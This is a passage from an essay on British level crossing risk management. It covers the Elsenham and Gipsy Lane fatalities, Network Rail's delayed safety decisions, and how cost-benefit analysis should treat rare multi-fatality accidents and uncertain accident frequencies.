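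Railway staff had proposed such a gate. According to Railnews (2012), a 2002 risk assessment said that "consideration should be given" to connecting the pedestrian gates to the interlocking, so that nobody could open them with a train approaching. A 2001 report had called for a footbridge or subway, according to a rail union quoted in RailUK's *Public inquiry called for over Elsenham deaths cover up*. Neither the families nor the coroner had seen that report when the 2007 inquest found the deaths accidental. Another person had died at the crossing in 1989. In a revised assessment, Network Rail ranked the crossing third highest for risk among the country's station pedestrian crossings, without allowing for the many schoolchildren who used it.

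After the documents came to light, ORR reopened its investigation in 2011. Network Rail pleaded guilty and was fined £1 million in March 2012. ITV News' *Network Rail fined £1m over two girls' deaths at level crossing* (2012) quotes the judge's phrase "culpable corporate blindness".

Network Rail (2006) recommended both locked gates and a footbridge within ten months of the deaths, which shows at least that they were feasible. The recommendation doesn't prove that a proper calculation in 2002 would have justified the gates, because two deaths change what a company is willing to spend. RAIB thought that the total risk at station pedestrian crossings was unlikely to justify upgrading all 97 of them, though the risk to individual users was high enough to need a detailed assessment at each.

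Locks would also have created new errors. RAIB listed people getting trapped between the gates, signallers locking the gates too late and passengers climbing over them. Linking the gates to the signals addresses late locking, but the gates then have to close earlier, and longer waits encourage climbing. This is partly why locked gates may also need a footbridge.

Relying on a person to remember to lock the gates is a weaker alternative. At Foxton in Cambridgeshire, in November 2010, a pedestrian waited for one train to pass, then opened the gate and stepped out as a second approached at 90 mph. He ran, and it passed very close behind him. RAIB's Moreton-on-Lugg report explains that the crossing keeper at Foxton could lock the gates with a button, but no equipment ensured that they were locked.

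The failure at Elsenham came after the assessment. A recommendation that "consideration should be given" to something requires only thought, so a company can leave it open without ever refusing it. A similar delay preceded the death of Olive McFarland, 82, at Gipsy Lane footpath crossing in Suffolk in August 2011. ORR's *Network Rail fined £4million for Suffolk level crossing fatality* (2016) describes substantial evidence that walkers could not see trains properly there. In what is evidently the same case, the law firm CMS's *Major rail company fined £4 million after crossing fatality* reports that one assessment that year had proposed cutting the speed limit from 100 to 80 mph, and another, three weeks before the accident, had suggested 55 mph. The changes were on hold until a senior manager returned from leave. A walker with the same view has 1.8 times as long to cross at 55 mph as at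 100 mph.

Network Rail knows of many crossings that need improvement, so some accidents will happen at crossings still waiting for work, even if it sets its priorities sensibly. RAIB's *Motts Lane* (2014), on a cyclist's accident, lists such cases in an appendix, but their number alone is not evidence of neglect. A fairer test is whether anybody reduced the risk while the crossing awaited improvement. A speed restriction needs no construction, and the court in the Suffolk case thought the company should have imposed one at once.

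### Disasters that have not happened yet

Cost-benefit sums treat one accident that kills ten people as equal to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE thinks society fears the large accident more, and that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect this. ORR's *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2020) warns that a single major incident could change Britain's good record at crossings.

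The weight given to accidents that kill many people at once can greatly affect how the budget is divided. If once in 100 years a train hit a lorry on a British crossing, derailed and killed 20 people, that would add 0.2 deaths a year to the present six or so. If each accident counted as the square of its deaths, the derailment would add 400 ÷ 100 = 4 a year to the weighted total, and preventing it would compete with footpath crossings for most of the budget. The evidence does not determine whether to use the square, a smaller weight or none.

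ORR says that companies must count rare accidents with severe consequences but need not allow for the public and political reaction to them, which is a matter for government and regulators. There is a good moral argument for this. Somebody who dies alone on a footpath crossing loses as much as a passenger who dies in a derailment, and extra money spent on preventing derailments because they make headlines can't be spent on making footpath crossings safer.

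A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how often the disaster would happen. No crossing accident has killed anybody on a British train since Ufton Nervet in 2004. If such accidents happened on average once in ten years, there would be an 11% chance of 22 years without one. The record therefore does not rule out a rate ten times higher than the one assumed above, which would raise the expected toll from 0.2 deaths a year to 2, without giving large accidents any special weight.

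RSSB's Safety Risk Model relies less on past disasters because it estimates risk from the type of crossing, the traffic and the speed of the trains. But an analyst making such an estimate can still repeat the mistake in the first example by multiplying the failure probabilities of layers that share a cause. The result may then be one accident in 550 years when the true rate is one in 50, which makes a timer or a lock look eleven times less valuable than it is. Checking for shared causes may therefore correct the calculation more than debating the value of a life would.

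Where the frequency remains unknown, the railway can do the calculation at both ends of the plausible range. If an upgrade is justified at one disaster in ten years but not at one in 100, the calculation doesn't settle the question. Managers then have to decide how much to spend on protection against a risk whose frequency they don't know, and they should record the reason so that the decision can't lapse unnoticed, as the one about the gates at Elsenham did.
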